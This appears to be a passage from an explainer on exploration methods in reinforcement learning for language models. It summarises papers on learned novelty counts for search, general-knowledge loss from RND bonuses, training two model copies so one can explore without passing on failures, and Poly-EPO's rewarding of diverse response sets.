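A learned count may better measure what is unfamiliar. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) trains a small addition to a language model to estimate how familiar each part of a solution is, and uses this estimate as a pseudo-count when searching partial solutions. Estimated novelty was high where the model introduced a new strategy, applied a theorem or corrected a mistake, and low for connecting phrases and simple calculations.

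### Damage to other abilities

Training a language model with an exploration bonus changes the same network that has to perform well afterwards. In a tabular method, trying a bad action affects only the estimates for that action, but training a language model to produce unusual responses can change how it behaves on unrelated prompts. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) added an RND bonus to the reward for maths problems. The responses became more diverse, but the trained model did worse than the base model on tests of general knowledge, which the maths reward did not cover.

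The paper addresses this by training two copies of the base model. One explores with the bonus. The other never receives the bonus and learns only from the successful responses that the first one finds, so the first can try many strategies that fail without passing them on.

Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, reward whole sets of responses rather than individual ones. A set scores well if its responses are accurate and use different strategies. They report higher pass@k and more diverse responses on a range of reasoning benchmarks.
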